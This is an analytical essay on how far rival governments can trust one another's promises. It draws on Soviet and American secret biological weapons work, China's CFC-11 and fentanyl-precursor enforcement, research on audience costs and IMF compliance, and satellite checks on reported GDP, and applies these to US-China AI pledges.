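Jefferson was a broader Pentagon effort to avoid surprises in germ and chemical warfare. In early 2001 its managers began planning to make a genetically altered anthrax strain, which Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997, to find out whether the vaccine given to American soldiers would work against it. Russia had repeatedly promised a sample but had not sent one. The spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said in the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), held on the day of the report, that Jefferson had been running since 1997 and that its existence had never been classified,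 although some details had been. She also said that the United States had not yet made its own version of the strain.

| Activity | Began | Evidence reached outsiders | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet programme, from the treaty's signing | April 1972 | October 1989 | 17.5 years |
| Soviet programme, from the founding of Biopreparat | 1973 | October 1989 | about 16 years |
| Clear Vision | 1997 | September 2001 | about 4 years |
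| Bacchus | 1999 | September 2001 | about 2 years |
| Jefferson's anthrax plan | early 2001 | September 2001 | under 9 months |

The reporters' main sources were Clinton and Bush administration officials, most of them unnamed. Some had worried about the projects, and others defended them, so the case only partly fits the exposure argument, which assumes a lone whistleblower. A journalist at the Pentagon briefing pointed out that the Times and ABC News had toured the Nevada plant, so somebody in the government must have agreed to the visit. The White House acknowledged the research the same day and called it purely defensive, according to RFE/RL (2001). Soviet and Russian leaders admitted nothing for more than two years after Pasechnik defected.

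Whether the projects broke the treaty is still arguable. Lawyers at the CIA and the Pentagon, and a review led by a White House lawyer, concluded that the projects did not break it, because their purpose was defensive. The quantities and parts also fell short of a weapon. But a State Department official argued that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the research "foolish, but not illegal" and thought the government should have done it in the open.

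The anthrax plan is easier to defend than Clear Vision, because the treaty expressly allows small amounts of a germ for protective work, while its clause on weapons has no matching exception. The CIA has to argue that its model bomb was not "designed" for hostile use, although the bomb it copied plainly was. That is a fair reading, but the Soviet Union and Iraq also insisted that their programmes were defensive. Some American officials conceded that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had run the same three experiments.

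Exposure did little damage to the United States. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) found few complaints abroad. Clarke said that nothing revealed so far had harmed the programme.

A few weeks earlier, the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the treaty. The agreement would have required governments to declare some of their defensive research, and inspectors could probably have visited the Battelle laboratory chosen to make the anthrax. Officials told the Times that keeping such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. Clarke denied any connection and said that inspections would expose American defences and companies' confidential information. On either account, the United States, the more open of the two countries, refused inspections that would have let its rivals check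 its compliance.

### How command helped the Soviet Union cheat

The Soviet government's control over its society explains much of the difference. It could put weapons laboratories inside civilian ministries and move army officers into a pharmaceutical organisation. It could also keep doctors in Sverdlovsk from learning what was killing their patients, and keep the text of a treaty out of the newspapers. A government with less power over ministries, employers and editors could not have built so large a programme or hidden it for so long.

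In Washington, by contrast, the CIA had to clear the project with its own lawyers, go through a review by several departments and argue with the State Department. Officials who lost that argument could take their doubts to a reporter without leaving the country. The CIA said it had also briefed the relevant committees of Congress. None of this stopped Clear Vision, but it meant that more people knew about the project and disliked it.

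The Soviet case supports the earlier point that authoritarian control makes it easier for a state to hide its own cheating. A rival that suspects the government itself of cheating should therefore not treat such control as a reason to trust it.

The Soviet leader also lacked full control over his own military. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing a timetable to destroy the stockpiles and the lines for filling weapons within 18 months, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat repeatedly won extensions, into 1990, and advanced research never stopped. When the West protested, a Politburo member sent Gorbachev a memorandum that described the programme but included false information. CISSM lists Gorbachev as one of only four people at the top who knew everything, but it also says that the KGB controlled what reached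 him and that the military lied to him.

Yeltsin did no better. He promised to dismiss the generals responsible but mostly did not, and he complained that his own deputies were stonewalling him. American officials said in 1994 that his decrees had "not filtered down to the working levels". The army may have defied him, or he may never have seriously meant to end the programme. CISSM leaves both possibilities open. Foreign governments could not tell which was true and had to discount his promise in either case.

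President Clinton had a milder version of the problem. The Pentagon did not report the Nevada plant to the White House, and officials told the Times that nobody had briefed him on any of the projects, although he took an intense interest in germ weapons. If he had assured another government that he knew of all such research, he would have been honestly mistaken.

### Why four years against seventeen is a weak comparison

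The lags in the table make exposure look more reliable than it is, because the table leaves out any American or Soviet project that nobody has reported. This omission matters more for the American figure, because people would base their trust in a free press on it.

The Soviet Union hid a weapons industry, while the United States hid an unfinished model bomb, a small plant running on harmless material and a plan for one strain of anthrax. A smaller project is easier to hide, which makes the exposure of the American work within four years look more impressive. But officials also speak more freely about work they believe is legal, and the Pentagon would probably not have let a television network tour a plant that was making real weapons. It is hard to say how long an American offensive programme would have stayed secret, and a comparison of only two countries cannot settle the question.

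Some American secrets lasted longer. From about 1965 to mid-1971, the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American germ weapons, partly through a Soviet military intelligence officer who was working for the Americans. After President Nixon renounced the weapons in November 1969, they spread the false story that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive programme. CISSM reports that the government itself rediscovered this operation only some two decades later, after a comment by Pasechnik.

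A free press can also choose to delay a story. The New York Times had evidence that the National Security Agency was eavesdropping on people in the United States without warrants, but it held the story for a year after the White House asked it not to publish. It acknowledged the request and the delay when it published the article in December 2005. A rival that needed the information during that year could not have learned it from the newspaper.

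In its deception, the FBI told Moscow that an American promise was false when it was true, which matters to the argument from openness. The United States had destroyed its stocks by mid-1971 and had invited senior Soviet officials to see the converted sites, but they were dismissive. Leitenberg believes that Soviet intelligence never accepted that Nixon had closed the programme. The deception may not have been the cause, because no Soviet document or witness yet found mentions it. Soviet officers were habitually suspicious, and some needed an American threat to justify their budgets. Still, the United States was an open society that had kept its promise, and this did little to increase Soviet trust in its word.

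## Chinese companies and Beijing's promises on CFC-11 and fentanyl chemicals

The command argument is about companies that break a limit their own government wants to keep. Two Chinese cases test it better than the German and Soviet breaches, which were the work of armies and ministries. In the first, foam makers used CFC-11, a gas that China had promised to phase out, and emissions returned to their old level about a year after foreign scientists reported the problem. In the second, Chinese companies sold ingredients for fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that has killed tens of thousands of Americans a year, and Beijing's cooperation has depended heavily on its relations with Washington.

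### The slower decline in CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that destroys stratospheric ozone. Manufacturers once used it in refrigeration and to blow bubbles into insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on such chemicals, industrialised countries gave up CFCs by 1995 and developing countries, including China, by 2010. China joined in 1991 and received help from a fund that industrialised countries pay into. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes a record of full compliance until the CFC-11 affair.

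CFC-11 still leaks from old foam and equipment, but emissions should have dwindled as these stocks emptied. In 2014 Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, noticed "bumps and wiggles" in measurements of air collected in flasks at remote sites and wondered whether he had made a laboratory error. Scientific American's *Mystery Solved* reports that he checked the result with three measurement methods, then consulted a second, international network of stations, whose data had begun to show the same thing. It took about three years to narrow down the source.

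Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (May 2018) that the concentration of CFC-11 had fallen by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.4% a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which suggested a new source in the north. Other long-lived gases showed no comparable change, so a general shift in how air moves between the hemispheres was unlikely to explain the growth.

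The team used a simple three-box model of the atmosphere to calculate how much gas must be entering the air to produce the measured concentrations, given how fast the stratosphere destroys it. Emissions came to about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000. More detailed models that used real weather suggested the increase might be as little as half that, because changes in the movement of stratospheric air explained part of the slowdown in the decline of CFC-11 levels. But no version of these models reproduced the observations without some increase in emissions.

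Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11 and not reporting it. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. If those reports were accurate, the share of CFC-11 leaking each year from old foam and other stocks would have had to double in fifteen years to explain the extra gas, which the team thought improbable. Measurements at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii suggested that the new CFC-11 came from eastern Asia, because after 2012 its autumn levels at the observatory began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases that the region emits in large amounts.

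Hawaii is too far away to show how much any one region emits. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan are much closer to China and take frequent readings, so they catch polluted air before it mixes with the rest of the atmosphere. Scientists can use weather models to trace that air back to where it came from, then look for the pattern of emissions that best fits the readings. In 2019 Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol led a team, including Montzka, that used this method to trace at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. Scientific American names two provinces, Shandong and Hebei.

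The rest of the increase is harder to locate because the two stations detect emissions well only from the part of China where about 35% of its people live, and large areas of the world have no station nearby. It could have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries.

### The undercover inquiry

Air samples can indicate which province emissions come from, but not which company. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that specialises in undercover work, began looking for the companies responsible soon after the scientists published. Its investigators bought chemicals online, tested them and visited foam makers.

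EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reported evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11, and executives described this as common practice in the industry. According to Yang, EIA used their statements to estimate that Chinese emissions averaged between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes a year from 2012 to 2017. This is within the scientists' range of 8,000 to 18,000 tonnes for the global increase. The agreement is encouraging, but EIA extended the claims of 18 companies to a whole industry, and the scientists' figure might be up to twice the true one. Independent laboratories later tested foam from some of the companies for EIA and confirmed the presence of CFC-11.

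Companies used CFC-11 because it made good foam and cost less than the alternatives. Yang reports EIA's theory that China's own regulations had widened the price gap. China tightened fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012, and in 2013 it began phasing out HCFC-141b, a replacement for CFC-11 that also harms ozone. Prices of the legal chemicals rose. If EIA is right, Beijing's efforts to keep its treaty promise on HCFC-141b gave companies a reason to violate the treaty's ban on CFC-11.

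This case gives the exposure argument some unexpected support, because plenty of people in the industry knew about the breach and talked about it. They did so to explain to supposed business contacts why their foam was cheap and good, not out of conscience. EIA's Avipsa Mahapatra told Scientific American that some bragged that municipal officials phoned to warn them before government inspectors came. The New York Times also investigated, and UNEP's *UN Environment statement on sources of CFC emissions* (2018) noted in June that both inquiries pointed to factories in China. The evidence that alarmed other governments came from scientists, campaigners and a newspaper outside China.

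Beijing had known for years that some companies were cheating. According to China Daily, a state newspaper, a government centre counted 24 cases of illegal manufacture and 44 of illegal use of ozone-destroying chemicals between 2010 and mid-2018. Fourteen cases involved CFC-11, and officials seized and destroyed 84 tons of it, less than 1% of the scientists' central estimate of one year's extra emissions. On this record, the breach was evasion by companies, since the authorities demolished the illegal plants they found, but they found very little of the illegal activity.

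### Beijing's response

At a treaty meeting in July 2018, the Chinese delegation denounced EIA for handing out its report, calling the accusations baseless and the methods of collecting evidence illegal. China had so far found no sign of CFC-11 at nine of 19 companies that EIA named, was awaiting test results for one, and was still investigating the other nine. The delegation praised the scientists' paper but suggested that researchers could tell the governments concerned before publishing, so that enforcement could start sooner. A government that wants to catch its companies could reasonably ask for this, but early notice would also help a government that wants to hide a breach.

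China's tone soon changed. By August, according to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, the Chinese embassy in London had reported that CFC-11 was found at one of the 19 companies and not at 12 others, and that six cases were still open. In November China admitted to other governments that its system for monitoring ozone-destroying substances was "extremely weak". Yang notes that China did not use the remaining scientific uncertainty as an excuse.

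China's fullest account of what it did is the *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), a government document that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) circulated without editing. Between August and October 2018, the environment ministry inspected 1,172 companies, used portable detectors to test some products from 394 of them, and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan. It inspected another 656 companies in the summer of 2019, and laboratories were still retesting samples from 37 of these when China reported in October.

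The ministry also destroyed three secret factories. One was behind a seafood-processing workshop in Dandong, near the North Korean border, where officials found 145 tons of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. The other two were in idle buildings in Henan province and held about 43 tons of finished CFC-11 between them.

Cutting off the raw material, carbon tetrachloride, was probably the cleverer measure. Only 16 companies in China produced it as a by-product, and they were much easier to watch than thousands of small foam makers. From June 2019 the ministry posted supervisors at all 16 in two-week shifts, including holidays. It also ordered them to install meters that recorded output continuously. Few democratic governments could have put officials inside every plant so quickly.

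Beijing used domestic informants too. Ten chemical companies set up a hotline that offered 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal production, sale or use, and notices of the reward went up in factories. An authoritarian government evidently finds whistleblowers useful when they report companies to the authorities, but the scheme doesn't help a rival that suspects the government itself.

The penalties were modest. In the first prosecution, the court fined the company 700,000 yuan, about $100,000, and confiscated twice that in profits, according to EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases*. The raids also found far less production than expected. EIA's Clare Perry told Cooling Post, a trade publication, that three small plants could not account for the 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year that the treaty's technical experts estimated illegal factories had made. Production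 can be much larger than emissions because most of the gas stays in the foam at first. Either many producers shut down before anyone found them or the experts' estimate was too high.

### How much command achieved

Even if the raids missed something, atmospheric measurements soon showed a large change. The estimates below correct for unusual winds, so their worldwide figures differ slightly from those of 2018.

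| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | 2008–2012 | Peak years | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 56 ± 5 | 69 ± 5 (2014–2018) | 52 ± 5 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | about 15 (2014–2017) | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

All the worldwide figures are uncertain by a further 10,000 tonnes or so, because scientists don't know exactly how long CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere. This uncertainty affects every year similarly, so it barely changes the estimated size of the fall. The pandemic didn't cause the fall, because emissions had returned to their earlier level before the end of 2019.

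Other governments learned of the breach more than five years after it began, and most of it ended less than two years later. Beijing's command over the companies failed in the first period but worked in the second. Beijing had the legal powers and the officials throughout, but it lacked detectors, laboratories and, it seems, much interest in whether the ban was working. Some local officials also sided with the companies. An order to obey the treaty had been in force since 2010, but it had little effect on foam makers who knew when the inspectors were coming.

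The timing leaves some doubt about how much credit the enforcement campaign deserves. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and of CFC-12, a gas that CFC-11 factories may also release, fell in eastern China one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 did. This suggests that production was already declining during 2017 and 2018, and the raids on the first two secret factories came only in July 2018. Montzka had presented his puzzling data at scientific meetings in 2016, so companies or officials may have had some warning, although there is no direct evidence of this. Eastern China also accounts for only about 60% of the worldwide fall, give or take 30 percentage points, so emissions must have fallen elsewhere too unless the true share is near the top of that range.

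Fast correction also cannot undo everything. The illegal foam is now in walls and roofs, and it will leak CFC-11 for years. Eastern China may have up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in such foam than before 2013. The damage to the ozone layer will probably still be small, because the extra production stopped in time.

Beijing had good reasons to act once the evidence was public. The government gained almost nothing from cheap foam, so *G*, the gain from a breach in the earlier inequality, was close to zero for the government, though not for the companies. Its reputation under the treaty was at risk, and perhaps its money was too. Japan remarked at the July meeting that it might be hard to keep up support for the treaty's fund if developing countries were still producing the gas. CFC-11 is therefore an easy case for the command argument. A government might be much slower to stop an AI company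 from breaking a limit if the breach produced a system its own army wanted.

### Western Europe's HFC-23

Democratic governments have also submitted emissions figures that air measurements contradicted. Keller and colleagues (2011) found that western European emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, were higher than officially reported.

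The Chinese case is more serious, because a treaty had banned the production of CFC-11. The European countries reported figures that were too low, which does not show that any government knew they were wrong. But western Europe had everything the exposure argument relies on, including competing newspapers, independent courts and well-funded environmental groups, and the reports were still wrong. As in China, somebody had to measure the air to find the problem. An employee is unlikely to expose a breach if nobody at the plant has measured the gas properly. Reporters can't see the gas, and a court can only order a company to hand over records that exist.

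The case for trusting Chinese state control would be stronger if the lesson of CFC-11 had lasted. Yang reports that rising levels of HFC-23 and methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, brought China under suspicion again in 2023 and 2024. *China Introduces New Regulations* (2026), by the chemical-regulation consultancy ChemRadar, describes a further ministry notice that tightens supervision of ozone-destroying substances and their replacements. The new rules may reflect continued attention, or earlier rules that did not work well enough.

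### Fentanyl and the move to precursors

Xi promised Trump in December 2018 that China would control all fentanyl-related substances as a class, and China kept that promise on May 1, 2019. Until then, China had listed variants of the drug one at a time, so a chemist could alter the molecule slightly and sell something the law did not yet cover. After the change, direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell steeply.

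The supply of fentanyl did not fall, because Mexican criminal groups made it themselves from chemicals known as precursors, which they bought largely from Chinese sellers. Precursors are harder to control than the finished drug because many have legitimate uses, so a government can't ban them all. When it restricts one, sellers can switch to a chemical used earlier in the process. Beijing kept its promise, but Washington gained little from it. A pledge to restrict one product therefore needs to account for what companies will sell instead.

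In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. In response, China's foreign ministry announced several countermeasures, including suspending cooperation with the United States against drugs. Joe Biden and Xi agreed to resume that cooperation when they met in California in November 2023, and in 2024 China imposed controls on three more precursors.

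In early 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods over fentanyl, first 10% and then 20%. He cut them to 10% after meeting Xi in South Korea that October, in return for Chinese action against fentanyl precursors. In November China began requiring licences to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico.

The two governments describe this history very differently. In his order imposing the first of the tariffs, Trump accused the Chinese Communist Party of subsidising companies that export fentanyl and its precursors, and of failing to stop known traffickers. By that account, the trade is close to cheating by the state. The Chinese government replies that its drug laws are among the strictest in the world, that it took the lead in controlling fentanyl as a class, and that American demand is the root of the crisis. It regards its help as a goodwill gesture to a country with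 its own drug problem, and the tariffs as a poor response.

Each account has some merit. A government that controls its internet and banks as closely as China's does could surely make it harder to advertise drug ingredients online. But China has a vast chemical industry with many small traders, and in the CFC-11 case even a treaty obligation went unenforced for years, with no sign that the leadership wanted it broken.

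### Unable or unwilling

U.S. officials can see that fentanyl precursors keep arriving in Mexico, but they cannot tell from this whether the Chinese government tried hard to stop the shipments and failed, or hardly tried. Some shipments would get through either way. If the evidence is about equally likely in both cases, it should not change a rival's opinion.

A rival can learn more from a change in Beijing's incentives. If shipments fell sharply just after a tariff cut, with no new detectors or inspectors to explain it, the rival could infer that Beijing had been able to act earlier and had chosen not to. If shipments did not fall, the rival would learn less, because the new licences might be for show or the sellers might be mislabelling their parcels.

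The 2022 suspension is a weak test of this kind. It showed that Beijing would use drug cooperation as a bargaining chip, since nothing about precursors had changed in the week of Pelosi's visit. China suspended its work with American officials, but its own drug laws, including the class-wide ban, stayed in force. Chinese police might have pursued traffickers as hard as before while Washington heard less about it.

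The main difference from CFC-11 is that no instrument measures the flow of fentanyl precursors out of China. Stations in Korea and Japan could record a fall in eastern China's CFC-11 emissions whatever Beijing said about its inspections. Border seizures depend on where and how hard officers look, and overdose deaths depend on Mexican producers, medical treatment and the number of people who use the drug. Deaths in the United States fell sharply in 2024, but researchers still disagree about how much of the decline was due to a tighter supply of chemicals from China.

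A rival deciding only how much to trust Beijing's pledges may not need to know whether Beijing is unable or unwilling to keep them, because they fail either way. The distinction matters more when the rival decides how to respond. Detectors, training and shared intelligence might have fixed much of the CFC-11 problem years sooner, but they would be wasted on a government that was holding back enforcement to win more concessions.

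## Statistical studies of whether democracies keep their commitments

The German, Soviet, American and Chinese cases may not be typical, since historians know about each one only because somebody exposed it. Political scientists and economists have looked for patterns across many more countries. They can't count undiscovered breaches, so they have studied observable things such as whether rivals give in to a democracy's threats, whether governments keep public rules about money, and whether official growth figures match satellite records. All of this is indirect evidence about AI pledges, and the work on threats is the most indirect.

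### Audience costs in a crisis

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) gave the best-known reason for believing democracies. In its mathematical model, a crisis is a contest of endurance between two leaders, either of whom can attack, raise the stakes or back down at any point. Backing down carries an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who expects a high audience cost won't bluff for long, so staying in the crisis gives the other side real information about his willingness to fight.

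In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon assumed that democracies have stronger audiences and suggested that they could therefore signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states. The result about audiences follows from the model's assumptions, but the suggestion about democracies depends on a factual guess about who can punish a leader.

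Early tests seemed to support the guess that threats from democracies are more believable. Researchers used a record of every threat or use of force between states since 1816 and checked whether the target responded with military action. Targets did so less often when they faced a democracy.

That comparison treats all autocracies as one group, though some autocrats can also lose office for a foreign policy failure. An autocrat can face audience costs if powerful insiders are able to remove him, if they would think worse of him for making a threat and backing down than for never making one, and if they are visible enough for foreigners to know he could be removed. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after winning over the KGB, which he did not control. Argentina's military junta removed three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983. But Kim Il Sung of North Korea once purged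 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo, and no foreign government had reason to think the remaining members would punish him for a failed bluff.

Sorting the disputes of 1946–1999 by type of government removes most of the democratic advantage. The estimates below control for military power, alliances, shared borders and the issue in dispute.

| Government making the threat | Estimated chance that the target resisted |
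|---|---|
| Stable democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party state | about 27% |
| Monarchy in which the royal family rules together | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime, in which one man controls appointments and the security services | 48% |

Of the regime types in the table, only personalist regimes differ from stable democracies by more than chance could easily explain. A target may also give in because it is weak or cares little about the issue, regardless of whether it believes the threat. Still, the pattern counts against ranking promises by whether a country holds elections. China is formally a single-party state, and other states resisted threats from single-party states no more often than threats from democracies. The more Xi personally controls appointments and the security services, the closer China comes to a personalist regime,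 the type whose threats other states resisted most.

### More than 200 threats

Downes and Sechser (2012) raised a more basic problem in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*. They found that the data behind the democratic advantage contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. In a summary that the political scientist Henry Farrell reprinted in Washington Monthly, they describe most of the cases as minor skirmishes, border and airspace violations, fishing boat incidents and other events in which nobody demanded anything. The data also counted victories by brute force together with victories by threat, although a threat that works should make force unnecessary. The criticism also applies to the table above, whose estimates come from the same record of disputes.

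Downes and Sechser then used a new dataset of more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, all demanding action from another state. Threats from democracies succeeded no more often than threats from other states.

This is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that democracies are no more credible. With a couple of hundred cases, a modest advantage could go undetected. Leaders also choose when to threaten. If democratic leaders know that others believe them, they may demand more, so they could succeed only as often as other leaders even though their threats are more credible.

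Later work on coercion addresses this selection problem. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates audience costs from a model in which leaders look ahead, so a country might accept a large audience cost for backing down today if it expects a lasting peace. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that when states can leave a crisis early, those that stay tend to be well matched in commitment and capability. Nobody can then predict the winner, and the outcome depends on the signals the two sides send during the crisis. They study nuclear threats rather than democracy, but their argument is a good reason not to infer credibility directly from a success rate.

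Studies of individual crises since 1945 have also found hardly any in which audience costs clearly mattered. Leaders avoid threats that would commit them firmly, and the public cares more about the policy than about whether a leader's actions match his words. Authoritarian governments facing a democracy's threats don't seem to reason about its voters the way the theory assumes. If that is right, Beijing may give little weight to Washington's audience costs even where they exist.

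### Why a promise of restraint is different

An AI pledge is an assurance that a government will refrain from doing something, possibly for years, whereas a threat is a warning of what it will do if a rival refuses a demand. Threats also depend on assurances, since a threat works only if the target believes that giving in will spare it. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, calls for a balance between credible threats of punishment and credible assurances of restraint, and notes that scholars have only recently begun to give assurances the attention they deserve. Most of the research therefore concerns threats, which are less relevant to AI pledges.

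The main difference is how visible the broken commitment is. When a leader publicly threatens war and then does nothing, everyone can see it, including officials in a country without a free press. But when an army secretly breaks a limit, voters can't punish anyone until they find out, so a high rate of missed violations weakens the audience cost along with every other loss that depends on discovery.

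Insiders in an autocracy are less useful in this case too. A politburo may know all about a secret breach, but its members probably approved it, and they won't remove a leader for carrying out their own policy.

The public may also judge a leader who backs down from a threat differently from one who secretly builds something a rival fears. The first looks weak or incompetent, while the second may look strong. In 1926, German nationalists were angry only at the man who revealed their country's secret rearmament. If voters care mostly about policy, a leader who breaks an AI pledge will face strong opposition at home only where many voters already wanted the limit.

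Research on threats therefore removes one reason to favour democracies, the claim that rivals clearly find them more credible. It does not show that democracies break promises of restraint as often as autocracies do.

### Keeping a promise about foreign exchange

In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons studied an actual promise, Article VIII of the agreement that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. For example, if an importer owes money for goods, the authorities should let him have the foreign currency to pay for them.

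Article VIII suits a study of compliance because countries choose whether to accept it. A new IMF member can keep its existing restrictions under a transitional arrangement that has no time limit. Once a country accepts Article VIII, however, the obligation is binding and permanent. The IMF publishes information on each member's restrictions, so Simmons could infer which countries had kept the promise. The IMF rarely punishes members, so fear of punishment is a poor explanation for compliance.

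Simmons found that governments tended to accept the obligation and comply with it if other countries in their region did. Countries with a reputation for the rule of law at home complied more, and the legal commitment had an especially strong effect on governments that had recently removed their restrictions. She argues that investors and traders can take their business elsewhere, so a government that has spent years persuading them that its law is predictable has more reputation to lose by breaking an international rule than one that regularly ignores property rights.

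Simmons's result supports trusting countries where law constrains the government, which may or may not be democracies. The legal scholars she discusses do expect liberal democracies to comply more, partly because their courts are independent, but she remarked that nobody had rigorously tested the idea. Democracy and the rule of law often go together, but an authoritarian government can maintain reliable commercial courts because it wants foreign investment, and an elected government can ignore its judges. A rival that treated elections as evidence of the rule of law would misjudge both governments.

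*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, a reply in the same journal, raises a serious objection to her evidence that the commitment itself changed behaviour. It points out that countries which accept Article VIII may already intend to keep their payments open. Standard statistical methods can adjust for known differences such as wealth, but not for a government's unrecorded intentions. The reply uses a method meant to separate such hidden causes from the effect of the treaty, and concludes that the commitment has little power to constrain states apart from the conditions that lead them to sign.

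The objection matters less to a rival than it might seem. If only governments that already mean to comply sign an agreement, a signature is informative even if it constrains nobody. But insincere governments must then have a reason not to sign. Article VIII exposes a country to regular consultations and to investors who notice new restrictions, whereas a government that signs an AI pledge with no inspection can get the diplomatic credit and do as it likes. Soviet officers recommended signing the Biological Weapons Convention for almost exactly that reason.

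The regional finding is relevant to AI too. Simmons argues that a country risks less by breaking a rule when many similar countries are breaking it, because investors can't easily punish them all. Only a few countries have frontier AI companies, so one prominent breach could make the next one much easier to excuse.

### Leaving after an election

A democracy can also openly abandon a promise after voters choose a new leader. In July 2015 the United States, five other powers and Iran agreed that Iran would limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal. Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the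 limits.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice. It joined under Obama in 2016, left under Trump in November 2020, rejoined under Biden in February 2021 and left again under Trump in January 2026. Both exits followed the agreement's withdrawal rules, so they did not technically violate it. In the Iranian case, by contrast, the United States restored sanctions it had promised to lift.

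Nobody needed a whistleblower to learn of this, and a free press could not have prevented it. Audience costs didn't prevent it either. Obama had made the promises, and Trump had campaigned against both agreements. Voters who punish a leader for breaking his own word have no reason to punish him for breaking his predecessor's, and those who disliked the promise will be pleased. Audience-cost theory assumes that a leader stays in office long enough to be embarrassed, which is reasonable for a crisis of a few weeks but not for a pledge meant to last ten years.

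A rival should therefore estimate the risk of an open exit separately from the risk of secret cheating. The miss rate has no bearing on the risk of an open exit. Public information is much more useful for estimating it, including opinion polls, party platforms, whether the legislature has approved the promise, and letters like the one the senators sent. An open exit also does less harm than a hidden breach of the same size, because the rival knows when to stop keeping its own side of the bargain. Iran, for example, began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. The warning helps a country less if it has already given up something it can't rebuild quickly, such as a lead in a technology.

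Brett Ashley Leeds and her co-authors studied what happened to twentieth-century military alliances when a new leader depended on different groups of supporters from his predecessor. Such changes made autocracies more likely to end an alliance early, but had little effect in democracies. A probable reason is that democratic institutions make an established commitment harder to reverse. The Iran and Paris cases therefore don't show that democracies are generally worse at keeping promises through a change of leader.

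Alliances are a favourable case, though, because many are formal treaties with broad support, and they bind allies rather than rivals. The US-China understandings of late 2026 look much more like the Iran deal, since they rest on the president's own authority, and the one on human control of military AI is unwritten. Trump's term ends in January 2029, about 26 months after he met Xi in Shenzhen. Xi has no fixed departure date, which may make his promises last longer, but his long tenure doesn't guarantee that he will keep them. He suspended cooperation on drugs in 2022.

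### Reported growth and night-time lights

Some AI pledges, such as the incident channel, are promises to report, so their value depends on whether a government publishes information and whether that information is true. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland found in 2011 that more democratic countries have more economic data available in the World Development Indicators, a World Bank collection. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) cites this result as a positive correlation. The result is relevant to openness but is little evidence of honesty, since missing data may reflect a poor country's understaffed statistics office and a complete table may be full of invented numbers.

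The economist Luis Martinez tested honesty directly. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, usually comes from an agency of the government that wants it to look good. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, the published version of the earlier paper, compared it with the light that satellites see at night. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary of the study, says that it covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. In outline, the calculation works like this:

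1. Economic activity produces light, and governments can't easily fake what a satellite records. So growth in light is a rough but independent sign of economic growth.
2. Martinez compares each country with itself over time. He also removes changes common to all countries in a given year, so a new and more sensitive satellite doesn't look like a worldwide boom.
3. He estimates how much reported GDP rises when light rises by 1%. Economists call this number an elasticity. Write *b* for its value in the freest countries.
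4. He lets the elasticity change with a country's score on the civil and political freedom index of Freedom House, an American organisation. Write *b* + *c* for its value in autocracies. He finds that *c* is positive, so the same growth in light goes with more reported growth there.
5. He assumes that without manipulation, a country's political system would not affect the elasticity. The extra amount *c* is then exaggeration, and autocracies multiply their true growth by (*b* + *c*)/*b*.

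Suppose a 10% increase in night-time light goes with a 3% increase in reported GDP in a democracy and a 4.05% increase in an autocracy. These numbers are invented, but their ratio of 1.35 means the autocracy overstates its growth by 35%, which is roughly what Martinez found. An autocracy whose economy grew by 2% would report 2.7%. To correct the reported growth rate, a reader has to divide it by 1.35, which lowers it by about 26%.

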